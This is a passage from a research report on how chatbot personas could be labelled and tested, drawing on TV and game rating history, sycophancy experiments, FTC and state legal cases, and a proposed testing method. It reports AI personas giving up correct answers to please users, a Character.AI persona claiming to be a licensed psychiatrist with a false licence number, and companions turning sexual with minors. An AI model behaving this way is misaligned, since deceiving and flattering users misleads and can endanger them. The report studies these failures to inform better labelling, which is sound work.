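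More parents had used the ratings (56%) than could explain TV-MA (47%), so some were using the system without knowing its strictest category. Familiarity didn't help much. Only 14% could explain FV in 2001, compared with 13% in 1998, although the 1998 figure also includes parents of somewhat older children. The share who could explain S rose from 44% to 52%.

Many parents were also wrong about who assigned the ratings. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents, Children and the Television Ratings System*, 31% of parents who knew of the ratings said correctly that the television industry rates its own programs, while 32% believed an independent board did. By 2001, the share who answered correctly had fallen to 24% of all parents. App store users could easily make the same mistake about self-declared ratings and trust them more than they should.

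### Predicting what a program contains

Even the parents who passed this test may not have known what to expect from a show. "Violence" counted as a correct answer for V, but the amount of violence depends on the age rating beside the letter. In Figliola's list of definitions, V means moderate violence on a TV-PG program, intense violence on a TV-14 program and graphic violence on a TV-MA program. The scoring was even more lenient for FV, where "violence" counted as correct without any mention of fantasy.

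For some years, a parent who had memorized every definition could still have wrongly predicted a program's content, because television companies applied the letters differently. NAB, NCTA and MPAA's *Joint Comments* (2009), a filing to the Federal Communications Commission by trade bodies for broadcasters, cable companies and film studios, describes the problem. Some companies put a V on any program rated TV-PG for moderate violence. Others added the letter only if the violence was near the top of the moderate range. The same program could therefore carry a V on one channel but not on another. The companies later agreed to use the letters to explain the rating, which put more letters on the screen.

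The 2001 survey asked parents who had used the ratings whether most shows were accurately rated, and 51% said yes while 40% said no. These answers are hard to interpret because a parent who is surprised by a show may have found a wrong rating or misread a correct one, and would give the same answer in both cases. The survey didn't have parents predict the content of an unfamiliar show and then check their predictions.

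### Why the industry's figures look better

In their 2009 filing, the trade bodies argued that their education campaigns had worked and that Congress had succeeded in its aim of empowering parents. They relied on the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents, Children & Media* (2007), a survey of 1,008 parents accompanied by six focus groups. In the survey, 81% of parents had heard of the television ratings and 53% had used them. Almost 90% of those who had used them found them useful.

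The industry took its good figures from an independent survey, but it argued only from awareness, use and usefulness, and left out whether parents knew what the symbols meant. This omission matters because, in the 2001 survey, 92% of parents who had used the ratings called them useful, even though hardly anyone could explain the D label.

The question about usefulness also went only to people who had used the ratings, so it missed parents who found the symbols confusing and ignored them. If 92% of the 56% of parents who had used the ratings found them useful, that is about 52% of all parents.

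Parents are also judging themselves when they answer such questions. In the 2007 survey, Fox News reported, two in three said they already closely tracked their children's viewing and their use of the internet and video games, and only one in five said they should do better. But of the two in five parents who had a television with a V-chip in 2001, 53% didn't know they had one, and only 17% had ever used it to block a show. Amy Jordan, who led an early study of the device, recalled in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *APPC Research Cited in FCC Report* that it was "neither well-understood nor frequently used".

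Figliola reports that in 2007 the FCC concluded from studies and surveys that the television ratings had limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent content. The trade bodies could still be right that parents who use the ratings like them, since parents can like a label that doesn't protect their children.

Newer statements from rating bodies have the same weakness. NCTA, the cable trade body, has said that a later survey underscores the "continued value" of the ratings to parents. According to a Better Internet for Kids meeting record, PEGI's director said in June 2026 that data show parents are aware of game ratings and that this helps them make better-informed decisions. He also acknowledged that parents who don't know about PEGI are harder to reach. Neither statement establishes that a parent who sees "PEGI 16" on a football game would guess that random card packs are the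 reason.

The trade bodies are right that parents have other ways to supervise television, which could partly explain low use. Of the parents in the 2001 survey who knew about their V-chip but had never programmed it, 51% said the main reason was that an adult was usually nearby when the children watched. Being nearby helps much less with a companion persona, because a parent in the living room can hear a violent film but not a conversation that a teenager is typing on a phone. The label may be all the parent has to go on.

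### Ages or descriptors

Parents prefer to be told what is in a program. In 2001, 55% said the content letters gave them the most useful information, and 18% chose the age ratings. But they understood most of the age ratings at least as well as the letters.

These results don't really conflict. TV-14 contains the age it stands for, and TV-PG looks like a film rating parents already know, but D could stand for almost anything. The survey is evidence against abbreviating content descriptors to single letters, but not against the descriptors themselves. Far more than 5% of parents would presumably have understood "suggestive dialogue" printed in full.

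A larger set of surveys also found that parents wanted descriptors. Between 2007 and 2009, two polling companies questioned 2,392 American parents for a study led by the psychologist Douglas Gentile, who also worked on the earlier study in which panels of parents judged ratings. Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study* (2011) reports that 76% wanted detailed content ratings as well as age ratings. A majority also wanted one system for all media. That idea had less support in the 2001 survey, where 40% of parents expected a single system to be more useful and 38% expected it to make little difference.

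Gentile's team also found that parents disagreed about the age at which each kind of content becomes acceptable. Regular churchgoers, for example, had very different opinions from other parents. Gentile called this "a stake through the heart of age-based ratings" and argued that an age rating must be invalid if parents disagree about the age.

If parents disagree, no single age rating will suit all of them, but a parent who knows that a ratings board is stricter than he is can still use its rating by adjusting it. To do that, he needs to know the reason for the rating. PEGI found that 75% of parents want the final say on what their children do online, regardless of any bans. Parents who want to decide for themselves need the descriptor, which gives that reason, more than the age.

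Longer lists of descriptors are not necessarily better. The study tested 36 kinds of content, and for about half of them, more than 50% of parents said they would screen the content for their child. A label could omit many of the others without most parents missing them. A similar survey would be worth doing for personas, because a provider could list dozens of traits that nobody uses to make a decision.

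### Labels that attract the people they exclude

A restrictive label might also make a product more attractive to the young people it is meant to keep away, which psychologists call the forbidden-fruit effect. In a Kaiser Family Foundation survey (1998), 42% of children who said their home had rules about television ratings also said they had watched a show they weren't supposed to watch.

This shows that a rule based on a rating often fails, but not that the rating caused the failure. The children may have wanted to see those programs anyway because their friends were talking about them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to give children the same description with different ratings and compare how much they want to watch.

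A persona's name can advertise the same content that its warning restricts. Amazon calls its adults-only Alexa+ style Sassy and describes it as "unfiltered". A 13-year-old may want to hear it because of the name, the warning or the lock. A provider could test the effects of the name and the warning by showing people the same persona under different labels. If the warning attracts children, plainer wording might tempt them less while still informing parents just as well.

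### Choosing a persona with sliders

Chatbot labels also have to work for adults choosing for themselves. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight personality sliders, each with five positions. The traits included vibrancy, decency, neuroticism and subservience. Participants set all eight sliders before a conversation and could then move one after each exchange. They talked to the chatbot about a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team project.

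Eight sliders with five positions each allow 390,625 combinations. The researchers had defined every position, but participants still had trouble predicting the combined result. One said it was "hard to imagine what the outcome of all sliders together could be". Some asked for a title or a visual summary of the whole personality, and seven suggested ready-made personas, such as a business coach, that they could then adjust.

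The request for titles deserves slightly less weight because the study itself may have prompted it. During the instructions, participants saw three example settings with titles, descriptions and pictures. One of those titles, "Blunt Expert", is also the researchers' example of what participants asked for. But the difficulty behind the request seems real, and people who had been shown titles would understandably miss them afterwards.

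People's adjustments also suggest that they couldn't tell from the trait names which settings they would like. In the conversation about the nightmare, 63.3% of participants followed a pattern the researchers call reactive, which included setting traits high at first and then reducing them after seeing how the chatbot behaved. Some of this may have been playing with the controls, since the interface encouraged people to move them.

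A quarter of the participants reported that moving the sliders had little effect. One said that a change of "a notch or two was not always perceptible", while another clearly noticed shifts in rhythm and tone. ChatGPT's controls for warmth and enthusiasm could have the same problem. If users can't tell two settings apart in conversation, separate labels will lead them to expect a difference they won't notice.

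### Liking a persona and noticing its errors

One experiment gives reason to doubt that users will recognize an unreliable persona and give it bad reviews that could serve in place of a label. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to make three personas from GPT-5.4-mini and compared them with the model's default. The objective persona put accuracy before agreement but was instructed to stay respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona was supportive and could gently point out mistakes, while the hard-sycophantic persona agreed with users even when they were wrong.

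The researchers first ran the personas through standard tests:

| Persona | Validates the user | Sides with both parties when each tells the same quarrel | Correct after repeated challenges | Correct on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 19% | 82% | 53% |
| Default | 78% | 25% | 60% | 54% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 63% | 9% | 54% |

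As with the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained, the personas score almost the same on an ordinary knowledge test. They behave differently when a user disagrees with them.

In the next part, the researchers randomly assigned each of 200 people one of the four personas to discuss social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants then rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The objective persona scored lowest on respect, averaging 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It also scored lowest on satisfaction, and lower than the default persona on trust.

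Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their experiment doesn't show whether the people who liked a persona noticed its errors. The policy questions had no correct answers, and participants never saw the chatbot's answers from the accuracy tests. It would therefore be unfair to say that people knowingly preferred a chatbot that misled them. They may also have disliked how the objective persona expressed disagreement more than the disagreement itself, since the prompts changed both.

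The similar ratings for the other three personas are more worrying. People rated the default and the hard-sycophantic persona about equally on respect, satisfaction and trust, although the default kept 60% of its answers correct under pressure and the hard-sycophantic persona only 9%. The discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges, so people may have had little chance to notice the difference. But many users will also judge a new persona after a few messages, and they could not tell from a star rating based on such impressions that the hard-sycophantic persona gives way under pressure.

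Sycophancy does not worsen results on every task. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the personas and revised their drafts. Another language model graded the final emails and found them about equally good in every group. Someone who wants help with an email complaint about the wrong pair of headphones may lose nothing by choosing a sycophantic persona, so a warning about sycophancy should include the situations in which it matters.

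### Features that help people predict

The evidence favors descriptors written out in full, with an age rating beside them for parents who want a quick answer. It also suggests that labels should state how strong a trait is, since the single letter V covered everything from moderate to graphic violence. In the 1990s, the cable channels HBO and Showtime used separate codes for mild violence, violence and graphic violence. Parents would still have had to learn those codes, a problem that words on a screen can avoid.

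A short persona title seems useful as a summary of many settings, provided that users can open it and see what it stands for. This view rests on comments from 60 people in a study that did not test whether a title improved predictions. The television surveys are larger, but they date from a time when parents chose among programs instead of conversations.

The evidence for separating traits that sound alike is stronger because it comes from measured behavior. "Supportive" would describe both sycophantic personas equally accurately, since they validated users 94% of the time. Either might suit someone who wants comfort after a bad day, but someone checking whether two medicines are safe together would need to know which persona gives up a correct answer when the user objects.

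## What the law does about false labels and what it can require

A provider that labelled both of those sycophantic personas "Supportive" would probably not break any American law, because the law deals mainly with labels that mislead people. The US Constitution limits a government's power to make a company add useful facts to its label.

### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) condensed decades of cases into a test with three parts:

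1. A company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The claim or omission is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people choose or do.

The FTC doesn't have to show that a claim actually misled anyone. It judges the overall impression, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. Companies aren't liable for every unreasonable misunderstanding, though. An American bakery can sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may think it all comes from Denmark.

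When a company aims a claim at children or seriously ill people, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.

The FTC (2016) restated the test in a later policy on advertising, which it limited to commercial speech, roughly speech that promotes a sale. A persona's label probably qualifies because it is part of how a company sells its chatbot. It is much less clear whether the persona's replies qualify.

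### Three persona labels under the test

The FTC generally leaves alone subjective claims, such as how a product tastes or feels, and exaggerations that nobody takes seriously. It is also slower to sue over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily judge for themselves, because their sellers depend on repeat business. The tone of a persona named "Friendly" fits that description, since anyone can tell within minutes whether a chatbot is friendly.

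Suppose a provider knows that its Friendly preset gives more wrong medical answers when users are sad, as the warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues did, and doesn't disclose it. The FTC judges an omission by what the company claimed and what buyers would reasonably expect, so leaving out helpful information isn't always deceptive. The label "Friendly" alone implies little about medicine, so the omission might well be legal. The provider would face much more legal risk if the same menu promised that every preset is equally reliable.

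"Does not change safety rules" is a claim of fact, and OpenAI makes one much like it about ChatGPT's presets. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats safety as material. That leaves the question of whether the claim would mislead anyone. It could mean that the same rules apply to every persona, or that every persona refuses dangerous requests equally often. The characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested started out refusing harmful requests less often than the default did. For a persona like that, the claim could be true in the first sense and false in the second, and the provider would answer for the second if reasonable users understood it that way. (Those tests used other models, so they are no evidence that OpenAI's own statement is false.)

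The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A provider that made a claim about its personas' refusal rates without comparing them would therefore not meet this expectation, even if the claim turned out to be true.

"Licensed therapist" looks like the easiest case of the three, because no chatbot is licensed and anyone can check a state's register. A provider could argue that no reasonable person believes a chatbot is licensed. That defense might work for a vampire's therapist in a role-play app, but it is weaker if a depressed teenager searched for "therapist" and picked the first result, since the FTC would consider how people in that position understand the label. A notice that characters aren't real would help the provider, but the FTC warns that routine disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message.

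When an amateur writes the label for a persona on a platform such as Character.AI, it is also harder to say who made the claim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Lawyers dispute whether it covers text the platform's own model writes.

### The hidden scene in San Andreas

The closest precedent is the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which Take-Two Interactive and its subsidiary Rockstar Games submitted to the ESRB for a rating in September 2004. They didn't mention that the game's code included an interactive sex scene, or that the disc held images that could make female characters partly or completely nude. Players couldn't reach any of this in normal play, and the ESRB's published rules at the time contained no instruction to disclose such locked content, according to the FTC's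 *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006). The ESRB rated the game M, for ages 17 and over, with five descriptors that included "Strong Sexual Content".

On 9 June 2005, two days after the PC version came out, enthusiasts posted a program called Hot Coffee that unlocked the scene. Console players eventually reached it too, using added hardware, special software and cheat codes. On 20 July the ESRB revoked the rating. The companies agreed not to contest a new rating of AO (adults only), which included an extra descriptor for nudity. They also agreed to relabel or recall their stock and to offer a patch that disabled the scene. Most retailers decided not to sell the AO version, and in September the companies released a new M-rated edition without the hidden content.

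The FTC then accused both companies of deception because they had advertised the game's ESRB rating without telling buyers that the disc also held unrated content that might change the rating. The boxes had reported the rating correctly, but many parents would have wanted to know about the unrated content.

The companies settled in June 2006 without admitting wrongdoing (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2006). The order required them to disclose, on packaging and in advertising, content relevant to a game's rating, unless they had already disclosed it to the rating body. It also barred them from misrepresenting a rating or descriptor and required them to maintain a system "reasonably designed" to make sure they reviewed all of a game's content before submitting it. The order's normal 20-year term would have ended in the summer of 2026.

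The FTC imposed no fine, according to Take-Two in the Los Angeles Times' *Take-Two Says FTC Approves Settlement* (2006). The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It could seek up to $11,000 per violation only if the companies later broke the order. But the new rating led to returned games that cost $24.5 million by Take-Two's account, which the FTC reported when it announced the settlement. A false persona label might likewise cost a provider more if app stores acted on it than if the FTC did.

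The FTC's argument would fit personas well, because a provider could follow every rule of a rating system and still mislead parents by advertising a rating based on incomplete information. The facts might be even worse for the provider than in the San Andreas case, since players had to modify that game to find the scene, whereas Common Sense Media's testers reached sexual roleplay with Grok's Good Rudi just by talking to it for a long time.

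But the companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. A company also couldn't review "all content" for a chatbot, as it could for a disc. The nearest equivalent would be an order to test the persona and disclose the results.

### Exaggerated claims about AI

The FTC has since used the same test against companies that overstated what their AI could do. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, and the FTC made the order final in February 2025. "Robot lawyer" is close to a persona label, and the FTC evidently treated it as a serious claim about what the product could do.

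Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, and the company settled in 2025. The case was simple because Workado had published a number, and a vague claim such as "remarkably perceptive" would have been harder for the FTC to challenge.

Both cases ended in settlements. The FTC's interest in AI cases also changes with its leadership. In December 2025 it cancelled its year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

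The FTC's work on companion chatbots is at an earlier stage. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm to children, and what they tell users and parents about capabilities, risks and the intended audience. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking. The answers could show what companies know about a persona when they write its label.

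### Suits over app ratings

States have their own laws against deceptive practices, and some attorneys general have applied them to app ratings. In August 2026 Pennsylvania sued TikTok, alleging that the company lied about how often sexual content, profanity and drug use appear in its app in order to get a 13+ rating (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Announces Lawsuit Against TikTok for Misrepresentations*). The allegations are so far unproven, and the state wants a permanent injunction, restitution and civil penalties (Net Influencer, *Pennsylvania Sues TikTok, Alleging App Store Age Ratings Misrepresent Content*).

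Pennsylvania's suit against TikTok treats a developer's answers to an app store's questionnaire as claims to the public, which seems right, since parents see the rating those answers produce. But the suit is difficult because Apple asks whether content is "infrequent" or "frequent" without giving a rate. Suppose one TikTok video in 200 shows drug use (an invented figure). A teenager who watches 200 videos a day would see about one such video a day, though 99.5% of the videos would show no drug use. TikTok could defend "infrequent" as reasonable, and Pennsylvania could reply that parents wouldn't understand the word that way. They would have much less to argue about if the questionnaire had asked for a percentage.

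In 2022, Indiana made a similar claim about TikTok's earlier 12+ rating. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because people download the app for free. In 2024, the state's court of appeals revived it, reasoning that users exchange their personal data for access to the app. The court did not decide whether the rating was deceptive, but its reasoning matters for personas because many people use chatbots without paying.

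Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, filed on 8 January 2026, concerns broader promises of safety. It was the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that Kentucky accuses the company of misleading parents and minors by presenting the service as safe and age-appropriate, and by not disclosing that chatbots could assure children they were real. The app's store rating was 12+ until 2024, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*.

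Kentucky is seeking $2,000 per willful violation in its suit against Character.AI and its founders. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports no court ruling on the allegations in the records reviewed that December. In September, a federal judge sent Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI back to state court, without deciding who was right (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

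### Personas that claim a medical licence

Pennsylvania has also sued Character.AI, under a law that doesn't depend on deception. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie. Its label was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by 17 April.

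The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could judge if medication would help, she replied that it was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a British registration. When he asked about Pennsylvania, she said she was licensed there too and gave a false licence number.

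The state argues that the company is practicing medicine without a licence. Under its Medical Practice Act, the state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, and it avoids having to argue about whether a reasonable user would have believed Emilie. But it has to persuade a court that a company practices medicine when a user-made character claims to be a doctor. The state is seeking a preliminary injunction. No court had ruled on the allegations when Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* discussed the suit in May 2026.

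Emilie's label could be read as the opening of a scene, much like "You are her prisoner". The licence number is harder to excuse as fiction because it answered a question about the real world. No label could have warned of it unless someone had asked the persona that question beforehand. The problem also extends beyond Character.AI. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave a Spotlight PA reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. On some of these services the reporter had to write the doctor's description, so those results show that the chatbots will accept the role, not that the services offer it.

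Some states no longer rely on general laws. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. California passed a narrower law in 2025 that forbids AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A ban on titles is easy to enforce with a text search. It would cover Emilie's label but could miss a character labelled "Good listener" that starts recommending medication.

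Character.AI may no longer exist when these cases are decided. Its owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is trying to sell its assets free of existing claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In early December, it chose Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale needs court approval.

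Forty attorneys general have asked for protections in any sale of Character.AI. They point out that the company restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse the restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer could also remove an accurate label that no law required.

### Notices that legislatures have required

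California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the most direct American attempt to require notices on companion chatbots. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". It must also say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

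The suitability notice is true but gives parents almost no useful information because, like Apple's age ratings, it covers everything on the platform at once. The reminders are more useful because they appear when a conversation has become long, but they describe only what all chatbots have in common, so users can't learn from them how a particular chatbot behaves.

Other states have tried to regulate ratings through the app stores. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that require stores to check ages and get parents' consent for minors' downloads. The Texas law would also make developers rate every app and in-app purchase for four age groups, and tell the store what content led to each rating. If an app sold companions one at a time, that might have come close to requiring a rating for each persona.

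A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, a week before it was due to take effect, and compared it to making bookstores check every customer's age at the door. *AG Chronicles* (2026), a newsletter on state attorneys general, reported that the judge based the decision on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The ruling was preliminary, and Texas appealed.

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. It doesn't require them to describe each persona. An older EU directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading claims and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, so it covers false labels much as the FTC's test does.

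China's written rules go further. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to publish which people, occasions and uses their service is suited to. Rules for humanlike chatbots that the Cyberspace Administration of China drafted in December 2025 would also require a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before minors use emotional companions. A provider could satisfy the 2023 rule with a sentence as vague as California's. But the Chinese government could adopt a more demanding rule without worrying, as an American legislature must, that a court will strike it down.

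### The limit on compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. The main exception for business comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about his services. A disclosure rule must also be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and not be unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply a much harder test to required statements outside this exception.

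California banned the sale of violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the box. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law, holding that games are protected speech. It wasn't persuaded that interactivity makes games different, since readers have long chosen the course of some stories, and it noted that the ESRB's voluntary ratings already helped parents. An appeals court had earlier rejected the label because, without the sales ban, an "18" would convey no fact and might wrongly suggest that selling the game to a minor was illegal.

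*Book People v. Wong* (2024) is closer to persona ratings. A Texas law required booksellers to rate the books they sold to public schools as "sexually explicit" or "sexually relevant" if either label applied. They had to weigh how explicit a passage was, its context and community standards. If the state disagreed with a rating, the bookseller had to adopt the state's rating or lose its school customers. A federal appeals court kept the law blocked. It rejected Texas's argument that the ratings were factual disclosures, because weighing many factors against community standards requires judgment.

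### Rates and judgments of suitability

A state might want a companion's label to include "Unsuitable for under-16s" or "Turned sexual in 12 of 1,000 test conversations on accounts for 14-year-olds" (invented figures). To write the first statement, a provider has to decide how much sexual content is too much for a 15-year-old, which is the kind of judgment that the court in *Book People* refused to compel. The second reports a test result, which parents could agree on even if they disagreed about whether 12 is too many. A law requiring the second statement would therefore have a better chance of falling under *Zauderer*.

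A good argument against this is that a state could hide its opinion in the choices behind a count and present the result as a number. Someone has to decide what counts as "turned sexual", which messages the testers send, and whether the label covers violence as well as sex. Some counts leave less room for opinion than others. In the tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the judge model and the human rater nearly always agreed about refusals but often disagreed about quality, so a refusal rate is much closer to a fact than a quality score is.

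Courts have also blocked requirements that looked factual. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected a rule that made companies report when their products had not been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The phrase refers to minerals that fund war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the judges objected that it carried a moral accusation. In 2024 another appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A required "misinformation rate" for personas could easily face the same objection.

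It is also uncertain how much protection a persona's replies deserve as speech. Requiring a label to count sexual scenes would look like an intrusion into literature if the replies are like a novel, but more like requiring a fuel-economy sticker if they are closer to a product's output. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death, declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Even if courts allowed the requirement, the burden of testing would remain an issue. OpenAI has the resources to test six presets, but a teenager who writes a character for Character.AI can't run a thousand conversations before publishing it.

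These objections are strongest for contested categories such as misinformation and for amateur creators. They are much weaker for a large company that has to report, using a published definition, how often its own companion turns sexual with accounts for 14-year-olds. A state could require companies to report that number and leave the age rating to a private board, which is how films and games are rated in the United States.

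## How to measure what a persona does

Before a company can report that its companion turned sexual in 12 of 1,000 test conversations, someone has to run those conversations and count how many turned sexual. This method is fairly simple, and many of the experiments described so far used a version of it. Deciding which users' conversations the tests should imitate is harder, and so is counting correctly when the behavior is rare.

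### A test procedure

1. Choose the behaviors and define each one narrowly enough that two people who read the same conversation would usually agree on whether it occurred.
2. Write the users' side of the conversations. Fixed messages are enough for testing single replies. For longer conversations, another language model can play the user.
3. Run the persona and the default on the same set, with the same model version, settings and type of account. Start every conversation afresh. Without the default, a tester can't tell whether an error comes from the persona or from the model underneath.
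4. Score the conversations. People can read a few hundred. For thousands, a tester needs a judge model, and people to check a random sample of its decisions.
5. For each behavior, report the number of conversations, the persona's rate, the default's rate and the difference, with margins of error.

The definitions might look like this:

| Behavior | What the tester counts | Conversations that test it |
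|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | The persona describes or proposes a sexual act | Romantic role play; everyday chat on an account for a 14-year-old |
| Insults | A remark that demeans the user, who didn't ask for one | Requests for feedback; a user admitting a mistake |
| Sycophancy | The persona drops a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason | Factual questions followed by objections |
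| Factual error | The answer contradicts a checked answer key | Medical and everyday questions, with and without a mention of sadness |
| Claims to be human or a professional | The persona says it is a person or holds a licence | Sincere questions about who is talking |
| Pressure to stay | The persona tries to change the mind of a user who has said goodbye | Users who have to leave for dinner, work or bed |
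| Refusals | The persona declines a request | Harmful and harmless requests, counted separately |

A tester also has to say whether a rate is per reply or per conversation. If a persona insults the user in 1% of its replies, and each reply is independent, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 40% chance of containing an insult (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Providers would presumably prefer to publish the per-reply rate because it is lower. To measure behavior that appears late in a conversation, testers can use the dialogue-prefix method and reuse the beginnings of long conversations.

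Each situation also needs several wordings. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) measured how models with assigned personas answered multiple-choice questions and found that changes in the prompt or settings could lead to "entirely different conclusions" about a persona.

### Personality questionnaires

A personality test would measure how a persona describes itself, rather than how it behaves. Most researchers use the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Such a test would be much quicker than measuring behavior, since a provider could run it in minutes and print the results as five bars on a label.

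*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers to questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-control with their behavior in tests of risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, a model answered a moral dilemma alone and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. About 24% of the links between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists have found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model clearly did better than chance.

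The researchers then instructed the models to be agreeable. On the questionnaire, the models described themselves as so much more agreeable that their scores could be used to identify which runs had the persona (a regression coefficient of 3.95). Sycophancy scores didn't help identify those runs (0.03), although at least one of the three versions of the persona had a small effect on sycophancy.

In the agreeableness study, questionnaire scores predicted sycophancy well on some models. That study ranked 275 characters against one another, while Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with a default, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A questionnaire might rank the characters on a menu correctly without showing how any of them differs from the ordinary chatbot.

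The Big Five may also be too broad. Even in people, such traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested narrower questions on 11 models, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. The Big Five still predicted almost nothing, but the narrower questions worked much better. When these questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behavior correlated at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, about as well as people's intentions predict their actions.

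When the researchers put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the correlation between the models' self-reported sycophancy and their behavior fell from 0.47 to −0.07. This suggests that the models had been following the answers they could still see. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Giving the models one of 30 character descriptions made their self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next, but didn't make their behavior match those reports. The separate test is the relevant one for labels because a real user's conversation never includes the questionnaire.

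### Scores that depend on the questions

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a more basic problem. A good questionnaire mixes ordinary items, such as "I worry about things", with reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Someone who just tends to agree will agree with both. Let F be the average answer to the ordinary items, R the average answer to the reversed items and m the middle of the scale. Then:

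trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint m is 3. A person who averages 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. On a questionnaire with only ordinary items, the two would look equally anxious.

Across 56 models, this kind of bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models answered all 300 items with the same number. More capable models had less bias, but still more than people. Meyer and colleagues also showed that choosing different items changes a model's profile, so a provider could probably make a persona look calm by choosing the questions. They compared different models answering a human questionnaire, so differences between strongly written personas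 on one model could be more genuine.

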